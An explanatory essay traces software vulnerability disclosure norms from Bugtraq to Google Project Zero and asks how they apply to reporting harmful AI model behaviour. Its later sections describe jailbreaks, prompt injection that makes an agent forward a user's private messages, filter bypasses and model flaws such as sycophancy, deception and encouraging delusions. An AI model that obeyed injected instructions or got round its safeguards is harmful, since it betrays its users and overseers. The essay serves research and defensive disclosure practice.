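# Disclosure norms for outside researchers who find harmful AI model behaviors

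## How software security learned to handle reports from outsiders

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to break its security. Vulnerability disclosure is the process by which someone who finds a vulnerability tells the product's maker, other affected parties and eventually the public. Many of the people who find vulnerabilities are outside researchers, also called third-party testers, who test a product without working for its developer as employees or contractors. Since the early 1990s, these researchers and software companies have developed norms, mostly through public disputes, about whom to tell first, how long to keep quiet and what to publish. People who find harmful behavior in AI models, such as dangerous answers or safeguards that fail, now borrow from those norms, but the norms fit unevenly because they were developed for a different kind of defect.

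### From private report to public advisory

A recent flaw in React went through the usual sequence in four days. React is a code library for building web pages, and many sites run part of it on their servers. On November 29, 2025, the security researcher Lachlan Davidson privately told Meta, the company behind React, that the server-side part decoded incoming data unsafely, so a stranger could run code on the server by sending a crafted request, without logging in. According to a timeline compiled by the security company Snyk, Meta's security team confirmed the report the next day and began designing a fix with React's engineers. By December 1 they had a patch, and hosting companies were putting protections in place. On December 3 Meta and the React team published an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and its remedy.

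Davidson was the finder and Meta was the vendor, the party that can repair the product. Volunteers who maintain free software also count as vendors. Meta's checks on the first day were triage, a recipient's first sorting of reports by validity and urgency. Vercel was a downstream vendor because its Next.js framework builds on React. New Next.js projects were open to attack by default, so Vercel had to pass the fix on to its own users. The public was everyone who ran an affected site and had to install the update. The four days between the report and the advisory were the notice period, or embargo.

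The site owners had little time to update. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, recorded that a working public exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) was circulating about 30 hours after the advisory. He released his own several hours later. The advisory came out on a Wednesday, so anyone who put off the update until the weekend was still vulnerable when the exploit became public.

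When a flaw affects many vendors' products at once, the finder may need a coordinator, a neutral body that passes the report to every affected party and helps time publication. The best-known case, from 2008, involved a weakness that Dan Kaminsky had found in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning site names into numerical addresses. Schneier's *The DNS Vulnerability* explains that an attacker could use this family of flaws to send people to a fake site without their noticing and collect their bank details there. The weakness was in the protocol itself, so nearly every DNS vendor had to patch. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports since 1988, published its notice on July 8, 2008, and almost all the vendors released their patches with it.

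The plan was to keep the attack's details secret until August 6, which would have given administrators about a month to install the patches, but the secret lasted thirteen days. On July 21, according to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an organization of DNS operators, a blogger speculated about the flaw and was mostly right, and a security firm's blog then confirmed the guess.

Both cases are examples of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions that a finder keeps asking, what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". People disagreed for decades about the answers, and most of the present rules came out of specific disagreements.

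### Bugtraq and full disclosure

In the early 1990s, someone who reported a software flaw to the vendor or to CERT/CC could hear nothing back for a very long time. The Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 in reaction to this. Its subscribers discussed vulnerabilities openly and in detail, whereas earlier discussions had taken place on closed lists of vetted experts.

Complaints in the list's first years were practical. In an April 1994 thread, one subscriber objected that a CERT advisory would name a security hole and list the vendors who had patched versions, but give no other details. Corey (1994) agreed in *Pro Disclosure*, adding that the advisories often left him wondering what the bug was. An administrator whose system came from an unlisted vendor could not tell whether it was at risk. In the same thread, Simmons (1994) hoped that the time from finding a bug to fixing it widely might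 drop "from years to months".

Vendors' silence also pushed finders toward the most aggressive option, full disclosure, which in the strict sense means publishing all details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix. A writer in the magazine of USENIX, a computing association, called open communication between finders and vendors "more of a myth than anything" and described researchers who posted working exploit code to pressure a vendor into acting.

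Jeremy Rauch, a founder of SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq, gave the period's fullest defense of full disclosure in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999). He used the term more loosely than the strict sense above. He thought full disclosure was compatible with warning the vendor first, and noted that Bugtraq encouraged its posters to do so. He opposed the "quiet" approach, in which only the vendor and a few response teams ever learn the details. He argued that the honest finder may not be the first, since attackers sometimes hold an exploit for months or years before anyone tells the vendor. Even when the honest finder is first, exploits tend to surface between the report and the patch, because others can find the same flaw. If so, secrecy protects users less than it appears to, and it keeps them from taking precautions of their own in the meantime.

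Rauch offered experience and no counts as evidence, though he did say that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overruns and that new exploits of this type had slowed from ten a week to a trickle. A buffer overrun is an error in which a program copies more data than it has room for. His account was too optimistic, since in 2001 the Code Red worm spread across the internet through a buffer overrun. He also acknowledged that nobody can say how much damage a published flaw would have done if it had stayed unpublished, and that is no easier to determine today.

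Still, Bugtraq established that the public was entitled to know about software flaws. Elias Levy, the chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, said in ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* that full disclosure had moved over ten years "from an extreme point of view to the accepted point of view". He had an interest in saying so, but the next two steps, both in 2000, concerned how long to wait before publishing flaws, not whether to publish them.

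### Two clocks, both from 2000

On June 12, 2000, a researcher known as rain forest puppy posted a disclosure policy to Bugtraq. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) explained that vendors had been responding to published flaws by saying "we were never given a chance" or by appealing to an unwritten standard for how many days' warning they should get. He wrote down a standard that applied only to himself and invited others to copy or change it.

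The first version of rain forest puppy's disclosure policy gave a vendor two days to make contact and then five more before publication. After some 400 suggestions from readers, he replaced this in *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000) with five working days to reply, followed by a status update at least every five working days. These deadlines covered only communication, and a vendor that kept in touch could expect whatever time the fix needed "within fair reason". The finder had to look for the right address, help the vendor reproduce the problem, and wait if the vendor gave workable reasons. In return, rain forest puppy asked vendors to credit the finder publicly. He discouraged payment because others might mistake it for extortion.

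The policy called it futile to announce that a flaw exists while withholding the details, because other researchers then go looking for it and may not feel bound by any policy. The DNS flaw illustrated this eight years later, when its details stayed secret for thirteen days after the announcement.

CERT/CC's problem was distrust. Russ Cooper, who ran a similar mailing list for Windows, told Government Technology that people had long suspected CERT of reporting flaws only to the vendor. Hernan (2000) responded on Bugtraq with *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which announced that from October 9, 2000, CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the repair required a change to an established standard. Vendors could therefore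 no longer keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, on the ground that this is already "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organization. CERT/CC also argues from experience that a deadline is needed, because when no responsible body will publish, finders feel they have no choice but to publish themselves to force the vendor to act. The present policy does allow CERT/CC to decline a report or leave it unpublished, so the deadline does not guarantee publication.

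### "Information anarchy" and the vendors' side

In 2001 there was a series of attacks by worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, including Code Red and Nimda. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed the people who had published exploit instructions. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that step-by-step instructions had been widely published for exploiting every vulnerability the worms used, and that some worms copied the published file names and code. He also disputed researchers' reasons for publishing. He argued that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, much as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He added that publication hadn't scared users into patching, because some fixes had been available for a year when the worms struck. He warned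 that if open discussion of flaws kept leading to attacks, vendors would "have no choice" but to protect their customers in other ways.

The copied code shows that publication made the worms easier to write, but it supports Culp's argument less than he wanted. Patches already existed for these flaws, and users were hurt because they were slow to install them, so keeping the flaws secret for longer before the fix would have changed little. Culp also offered nothing to finders whose vendors never produced a patch, which was the complaint that had drawn people to Bugtraq. The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), itself a hostile commentary, reported that large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

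Despite the rhetoric, Culp and rain forest puppy agreed that a researcher should first tell the vendor privately and help while it works on a patch. They disagreed about what should happen when the vendor stalls and about whether to publish exploit code. The question of exploit code is still not fully settled. In 2025 Davidson held his exploit back until another was circulating, while Google's Project Zero team defends publishing demonstration code, arguing that turning it into an attack usually takes substantial further work.

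Culp's essay pushed vendors to think about their own responsibilities. In November 2001 Microsoft presented a plan for a standard on reporting and handling vulnerabilities, which drew both criticism and praise (eWEEK, *Microsofts Grand Security Plan*, 2001). A draft on "responsible disclosure", then the popular term, followed in 2002. Christey (2002), in *it's all about timing*, said that much of it was based on rain forest puppy's policy, which had focused on the researcher. The draft added matching instructions for vendors, so that when a finder waited a set number of days for a reply, the vendor had a duty to send one.

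Two international standards eventually set out how vendors should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and issues advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, published in 2013, covers the vendor's internal work, from checking a report to releasing the fix. With both standards available, vendors could no longer plausibly claim that they lacked guidance on handling reports well. Neither standard sets a date after which a finder may publish, so the debate over disclosure deadlines continued elsewhere.

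### Project Zero and the fixed date

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for serious flaws in Google's and other companies' products. For over a decade before the team set deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose when to publish. The team calls that arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", though most people now use the phrase for agreed deadlines too. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team therefore decided to publish flaws after 90 days, whether or not the vendor had fixed them. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws reported under that rule before the details came out.

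Project Zero's early enforcement caused a dispute when Apple and Microsoft missed the deadline and it published anyway. In February 2015 it relaxed the rule, giving vendors up to 14 extra days if they had a patch scheduled within that time, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). One case behind the change was a regular monthly update that fell two days after the deadline. Vendors could win small adjustments like this, but the finder still set the deadline.

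Google Project Zero's later revisions dealt with what happens once a patch exists. From January 2020 the team waited the full 90 days before publishing details, even when the fix came early, in the hope of more thorough patches. In 2021 it moved to "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and users 30 more to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave the example of a flaw patched on day 47, whose details would come out on day 77. In July 2025 the team began a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, that it had done so. Willis (2025) explained that the original vendor often has a fix well before downstream companies ship it, a delay he called the "upstream patch gap".

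Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's current rule, "Full 90", in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13, 2026. The team now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The rule removes most of the earlier provisions, including the grace period and the extra month for installing patches. The standing exceptions are flaws that attackers are already exploiting (which follow a separate Google policy), flaws that others have already made public, and cases where the vendor asks for publication. The team may also make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

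AI is the reason for the change. Silvanovich wrote that language models help attackers find the same bugs and work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and that they also help the team find several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Three days later the AI company Anthropic, which reports flaws that its models find in other people's software, cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that Anthropic is seeing more independent rediscovery of the same bugs, though it gives no rate. Rauch's 1999 argument, once made by a mailing list's defenders, now appears in the policies of two large companies, and the quiet period has shrunk as people came to accept it.

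### What is different about an AI model

In every case so far, engineers had something specific to repair. React's engineers could find the code that decoded data unsafely and rewrite it in about a day. An AI model's behavior comes from training instead. A program adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well, and further training on examples and feedback then pushes it toward the behavior the developer wants. If the model encourages a distressed user to harm himself, its developers have no faulty line of code to find and rewrite.

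A model's output also varies, because most systems pick each next piece of text partly at random. The same question can get a refusal on one run and a dangerous answer on another, so the developer may not be able to reproduce an honest report on the first try. The product changes too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reporting systems, noted that a developer needs to know the model, the version and the means of access, since one name such as Claude covers many of each. Triaging a model report may therefore require finding out how often the flaw appears and in which version, whereas software triage is mostly about whether the flaw is real.

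Developers use two main kinds of safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add separate filters that check inputs or outputs and block those classified as harmful. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a tester who gets no answer often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model refused, or the user interface cut the reply short.

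A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. A transferable flaw also works on models from other developers, so its finder is in a position similar to Kaminsky's in 2008. Jailbreaks resemble software vulnerabilities in that both involve an attacker. A behavioral flaw is any tendency of a model to act in a harmful or unwanted way, and many such flaws appear without an attacker. The self-harm example above would count even if the user had asked an innocent question.

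Repairing a model also differs from repairing software, because neither of the developer's options gives the assurance of a corrected line of code. Retraining the model takes time and may disturb other behavior, while adding or adjusting a filter is faster but may stop only known wordings. The developer of a hosted model can distribute a fix more easily than Meta could, because the model runs on the company's own machines and a change there reaches every user without anyone installing anything. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, however, and the developer cannot recall or patch the downloaded copies, so for those copies the waiting period never ends in a fix.

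AI developers test their models in-house and also contract or invite outsiders to test them, often before release. Much of this testing is "red teaming", in which the tester plays the part of an adversary. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues thought all of these kinds of testing were useful, but argued that invited testing lacks independence because the company chooses the testers. They focused on outside researchers who test models after release. These researchers have found, among other things, weaknesses in how models handle languages with little training text. The software norms were built for outsiders like these, who have to decide whether to report a problem at all because, unlike employees and contractors, they don't do it as part of their job.

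In AI, researchers still make that decision much as security researchers did on Bugtraq in 1994. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found from informal discussions that researchers disagreed widely about whether to notify a company before publishing, and whether to release their prompts or only their conclusions. Two years later Longpre and colleagues reported that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that many jailbreaks are simply posted on social media. Under the software norms, a researcher would report the flaw privately, wait a fixed number of days, and then publish. This assumes that both sides can recognize a flaw, that the developer can fix it within the period, and that publishing the details after the fix does more good than harm. Any of these assumptions may fail for AI models, so it is an open question which of the norms still work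 for them.

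## What counts as a reportable flaw in an AI model

When Davidson told Meta that a stranger could run code on servers using React, he was clearly reporting a vulnerability. The standard definition comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which keeps the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. The program defines a vulnerability as a problem in software, hardware or a service that results from an exploitable weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an attacker can read data, change data or take the system down.

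Many complaints about AI models don't involve a vulnerability in the CVE sense. For example, a model for screening job applicants might mark women down even though it leaks nothing, no intruder has altered it, and it runs without trouble. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" for such cases and defined it as unexpected behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. Intent means the model's stated purpose, including whom it is for and how well it should perform. Scope means the limits of its intended operation, including weaknesses that the developer already knows about and doesn't expect to fix within a year.

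Longpre and colleagues used a wider definition in FLARE-AI, which is both a study and an open-source reporting form. They define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviors that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define a vulnerability in the same words as a hazard, but security professionals use the term "vulnerability" and safety engineers use "hazard".

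A form that routes reports to the right people needs a more precise definition of a flaw. FLARE-AI therefore has the reporter answer two yes-or-no questions, which sort reports into four types.

| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | No bad intent involved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has already happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

An incident is an event, while a hazard or a vulnerability is an ongoing condition that can cause many events. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) discusses two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing decisions that a chatbot had invented. Each filing was an incident caused by the same flaw, a tendency to invent court decisions even when no one is attacking the model.

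### Whose policy a flaw violates

McGregor and colleagues asked whether the invented citations reflected a known failure rate that users should expect or a deeper problem that the developer should disclose. The answer depends partly on what the developer has promised.

At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days in August 2024 looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organizers gave them a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and limits. A report succeeded only if it showed that the model fell short of the card, which the organizers had deliberately made too ambitious by claiming that OLMo supported all common uses. Participants filed 200 reports.

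One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that OLMo's model card seemed to cover legal advice, then showed that the model gave such advice readily and that some of it was wrong or invented. The judges responded by rewriting the card to exclude legal advice, but the model stayed the same. McGregor and colleagues expected the new wording to make invented citations much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because the wording only helps if a lawyer reads the card before using the model.

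The episode shows a weakness in any definition that depends on the developer's own documents. A developer can resolve a report by withdrawing the promise, and a developer that promises little will have few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues contrasted Meta's extensive model card for Llama 2 with Mistral's sparse card for a base model, which was meant for other companies to adapt and build into their own systems. Because of that purpose, many flaws that were reportable in Llama 2 did not count in Mistral's model.

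To limit developers' ability to dismiss reports about unintended uses, Cattell and colleagues proposed a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope whether or not the developer intended it. If many people used a chatbot for emotional support, its developer could no longer dismiss complaints by saying it had built an office assistant. However, the proposal doesn't specify how many users are enough, and usually only the developer knows how many people use a model for a given purpose.

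The proposal also calls for an independent panel to hear appeals. The developer first checks that the submitted examples match the complaint, then decides whether the behavior is in scope and contradicts the stated intent. If the developer rejects the complaint, the reporter can appeal. The developer can then show the panel confidential data without making it public, for instance to argue that the reporter's examples are unrepresentative. Similarly, MITRE, which manages the CVE catalog, settles disputes there. At the DEF CON event, volunteers helped participants argue their side, but the judges came from OLMo's developer and its safety partner, so the event is weak evidence of how an independent panel would work for AI.

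*Building Trust* (2024) called for a central, neutral body that would number AI safety hazards the way CVE numbers vulnerabilities. The reporter and the model's provider would first have to jointly establish that the problem is a hazard, so an uncooperative provider could delay the numbering.

Under FLARE-AI's phrase "explicit or implicit policy," outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's documents. A tester can report a model that coaches a user toward self-harm even if no document rules out that behavior. But people disagree about what the implicit policy is. At DEF CON, judges found that some outputs were harmful or harmless depending on why the user wanted them, and that some were illegal in one country and ordinary in another. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that deciding what is reportable involves value judgments about acceptable AI behavior, and that others may reject theirs.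 The implicit policy is clear enough for extreme cases, but for others, such as political bias, a reporter and a developer may never agree that there is anything to fix.

### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for its own use. The policy, dated August 27, 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

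To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly apply it.

Ordinary security holes generally qualify as reportable flaws, as does the small minority of safeguard weaknesses tied to high-priority dangers such as hacking or biological weapons. That minority includes universal jailbreaks, which could be used for such purposes. Most other problems with a model's behavior count as behavioral flaws. Transluce's examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, deception, harm to mental health, extremism, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors.

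The categories do not rank severity, as the inclusion of grooming shows. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot must not groom a child. Grooming presumably counts as a behavioral flaw because the harm comes from the model's own behavior, without an attacker exploiting a weakness, and because developers have no specific fix for it.

Transluce uses these conditions to decide whether to warn the developer before publishing. It generally does so for a security vulnerability and decides case by case for a behavioral flaw. Delaying publication protects people only if attackers could use the details and a fix is on the way, which is roughly what the second and third conditions require. The CVE definition has no such requirement, so a software vulnerability still counts as one if it has no patch.

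A universal jailbreak for a hosted model can meet all three conditions. The same jailbreak for an open-weight model is at least as dangerous, but it fails the third condition, which depends on a fix, because nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded. Transluce makes an exception that lets it withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially where no one can patch the system. The exception is sensible, but it means that a tester can't use the category alone to decide how careful to be.

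### Five cases

A chatbot that shows one customer another customer's files has a security vulnerability on any of the definitions above, because everyone agrees the behavior is bad, a thief could use it, and engineers can correct the access rules. The classification is less clear when the private data comes from the model itself. Models memorize some of their training text, and researchers have found ways to make ChatGPT repeat it. Cattell and colleagues classed that attack as a systematic error in the model rather than a security hole in the software around it. Engineers can block the specific attack, but the memorized text stays in the parameters until someone retrains the model.

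An agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as browsing or sending email. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page obeys them and forwards the user's private messages. Security engineers call this prompt injection. It easily meets Transluce's first two conditions. It usually meets the third as well, because developers can't yet prevent these attacks but can limit the damage, for example by making the agent ask before it sends anything. The same attack on a chatbot with no access to anything may be harmless, as Cattell and colleagues noted. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents under a safety program separate from its older program for security vulnerabilities, so the flaw's label may depend on who receives the report.

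A universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons is the hardest case to classify. Transluce classifies such jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, and OpenAI runs a private program for finding them. The dispute is over whether a fix exists. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, replied that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both researchers have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they have experience and a stake in the matter.

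Both positions can be right because they concern different things. A developer can usually block the jailbreak in a particular report but can't promise that there won't be another. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Software vendors have the same problem with buffer overruns, and none refuses a report of one just because others remain. The comparison isn't perfect, since a slightly reworded jailbreak may get past the new filter. But the UK's AI Security Institute has found that safeguards appear to be improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which would be surprising if repairs achieved nothing. A specific universal jailbreak for biological weapons in a hosted model therefore passes Transluce's test.

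A chatbot that encourages a user's delusion has a behavioral flaw, even though no attacker is involved and people disagree about where sympathetic listening ends and encouragement begins. The result may be worse for the user than a leaked file. Under FLARE-AI's questions, the flaw is a hazard until it hurts someone and an incident afterward. The developer can retrain the model to challenge false beliefs more often, but this may make it cold or argumentative with other users.

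Finally, suppose a model falsely states that a named person committed a crime, an invented answer that developers call a hallucination. The developer learns little from a single hallucination, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compared this to a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. If the model repeats the accusation whenever anyone asks about that person, the error is systematic and counts as a behavioral flaw. The developer could block all answers about the person, but that would remove the true ones too.

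### What developers accept

A developer may refuse a report even when the flaw meets any of these definitions. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, measured how often this happens by examining the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research company. They searched each vendor's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web for a policy, and found 168 documents. They coded every passage about AI. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed.

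Of the vendors studied, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The 36% figure overstates the problem for someone testing a chatbot, because only 8% of companies that provide generative models had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. Still, only about half of the model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities or listed AI products as open to reports.

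Within the policies that did mention AI, Piao and colleagues counted how often each type of problem was in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
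| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security holes or threaten their own property, but they are less willing the more a problem concerns what the model tells people. Only 3 of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks put them in scope. These numbers are small and don't show how many AI companies refuse jailbreak reports, since most of the 264 companies had no rule either way. Companies may also fix problems their policies don't mention. The coding company Cursor, for example, had fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI.

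The audit ran to August 2025, and some developers have since opened new channels. But a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks.

Piao and colleagues recorded the reasons vendors gave for excluding problems. Eight vendors excluded problems without a demonstrable impact, and seven described the behavior as expected of a language model. Five cited problems that testers can't reproduce, four cited low risk, and two, including OpenAI, cited problems they can't directly fix. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

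Google's last point is right about many jailbreaks. Someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing at him harms nobody, and OpenAI reasonably excludes such reports. But the point doesn't hold for jailbreaks that produce help with weapons, because the victims are outside the conversation. "Expected behavior" is also a poor answer when the developer has trained the model to refuse the request, because that training set the policy the jailbreak violates. Two UK government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, have backed programs for reporting ways around safeguards and compared their value to that of vulnerability disclosure in ordinary software (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*).

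The vendors have a better case on harmful output in general. Piao and colleagues observed that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. They also compared the vendors' policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overcounts the kinds of incidents that interest journalists. Despite the gap, Piao and colleagues recommended separate safety channels and better monitoring rather than adding these problems to the scope of vendors' security programs. That seems right for most behavioral flaws, provided that someone reads the reports.

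### When the developer can't reproduce it

Five vendors excluded problems that testers can't reproduce. That requirement would have been fair for the React vulnerability, because the crafted request worked every time, but it can exclude serious flaws in a model.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a delusion in 0.2% of the conversations in which a user describes one. An outsider reports this, and an employee doing triage tries a similar conversation 20 times. Each try has a 99.8% chance of going well, so if the tries are independent, the chance that all 20 go well is 0.998^20, or about 96%. Even a careful employee would probably see nothing wrong and might close the report.

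To have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior even once, the employee needs enough tries to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%:

0.998ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,500

In a million such conversations, the chatbot encourages about 2,000 delusions. The employee's 20 clean tries are consistent with this, since they are good evidence only against rates above about 14%.

The real situation may be worse, because the calculation assumes that the employee's test conversations resemble users' conversations. If the behavior appears only after weeks of chatting, or only with users who write in a certain way, even 1,500 short tests may miss it. A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's rule that an agent hijacking must work at least half the time, would exclude this flaw.

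Developers have reason to be suspicious of weak evidence. Someone who tries 1,500 prompts and submits a screenshot of the worst answer has shown only that the failure rate isn't zero, which is true of every model. At DEF CON, the most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave a single example of a known type of failure and no evidence of a systematic problem. One security engineer kept submitting individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges wanted more. After several conversations with them, he wrote reports showing that he could systematically get past OLMo's filter, and he won an award for the best body of work.

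The amount of evidence a report needs depends on the harm. Cattell and colleagues described a range from events that a developer can't accept even once to errors that matter only across billions of cases. One example should be enough if a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, which is at the first extreme. If a model encourages a user's delusion, the developer needs to know how often this happens, because it has to decide whether to retrain the model and risk making it worse for other users.

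### What to put in a report

A report of a behavioral flaw should state how many times the reporter ran the test and how many times the behavior appeared, and include the runs where nothing went wrong. The DEF CON software logged every prompt and answer, which prevented participants from showing the judges only the failures. Even a thorough test leaves the true rate uncertain. If the behavior appears 3 times in 1,500 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.04% to 0.6%. This estimate is still far more useful to a developer than a screenshot, and the developer can run a larger test from the same prompts.

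The reporter also needs to explain how they judged the answers, since two people may disagree about whether a reply encouraged a delusion. McGregor and colleagues thought a tool for labeling answers by hand would have improved the DEF CON reports more than any other addition.

The developer needs the model version, the means of access, the exact prompts, any earlier conversation, the settings and the date. The date matters because a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone, and the reporter's log may then be the only evidence that the flaw existed. Cattell and colleagues suggested that developers keep the examples and rerun them on later models, since a flaw fixed in one version may return in the next.

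The reporter should describe what the whole product did and be cautious about diagnosing the cause. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argued that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. For example, when OLMo's filter caught a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the reply. OLMo could still ignore the instruction, which made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see this design from outside.

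The reporter should then identify the policy the behavior violates, citing the relevant passage if it contradicts the model card or the developer's published rules. If no written rule applies, they have to state the implicit one, explain who could get hurt and how, and say whether this has already happened and whether an attacker could cause it deliberately. OpenAI also wants reporters to recommend fixes, according to SecurityWeek. That request is reasonable for a hijacked agent but harder to meet for a behavioral flaw, because an outsider can't see how the developer trained the model.

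Some evidence should stay out of the report. Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material, real or generated, can be a crime, so FLARE-AI screens for it at the start and, if it is involved, stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Repeating a weapons jailbreak test 1,500 times would mostly produce more dangerous instructions.

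## Private notice and publication deadlines

A researcher who has documented a flaw in a model still has to decide when to tell the public. Under coordinated disclosure the answer is to tell the developer first and wait, but waiting has a cost, because people keep using the product without knowing about the flaw. The case for accepting that cost rests on four premises:

1. Attackers don't already know about the flaw and probably won't find it during the wait.
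2. The developer can fix it in that time.
3. A deadline makes the developer act.
4. Users would gain little from knowing sooner.

When all four hold, the case is strong. Suppose a fix takes 60 days, and attackers who know about the flaw do 1 unit of harm a day until the fix arrives. If the finder publishes at once, attackers have the full 60 days and do 60 units of harm. If the finder waits, suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers find the flaw on their own, at a random time in the period. On average they would then have half the period left, so the expected harm is

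0.10 × (60 / 2) × 1 = 3 units

Even if attackers were certain to find the flaw at some random time, waiting would cause 30 units of harm, half as much as publishing. The example assumes that every user gets the fix on day 60. That is about right for a hosted model but too optimistic for software like React, which site owners had to update themselves.

### What attackers already know

In 2004 one security researcher questioned whether finders should report flaws at all, even privately. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered someone who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw. If the finder tells the vendor, the vendor releases a patch and an advisory together. Attackers learn about the flaw from the advisory and break into computers whose owners are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless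 an attacker finds the same flaw. The attacker then exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and the public break-ins follow once somebody notices. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting reduces the expected harm only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks cost 25 and the public ones 100, for example, reporting helps only when p is above 80%.

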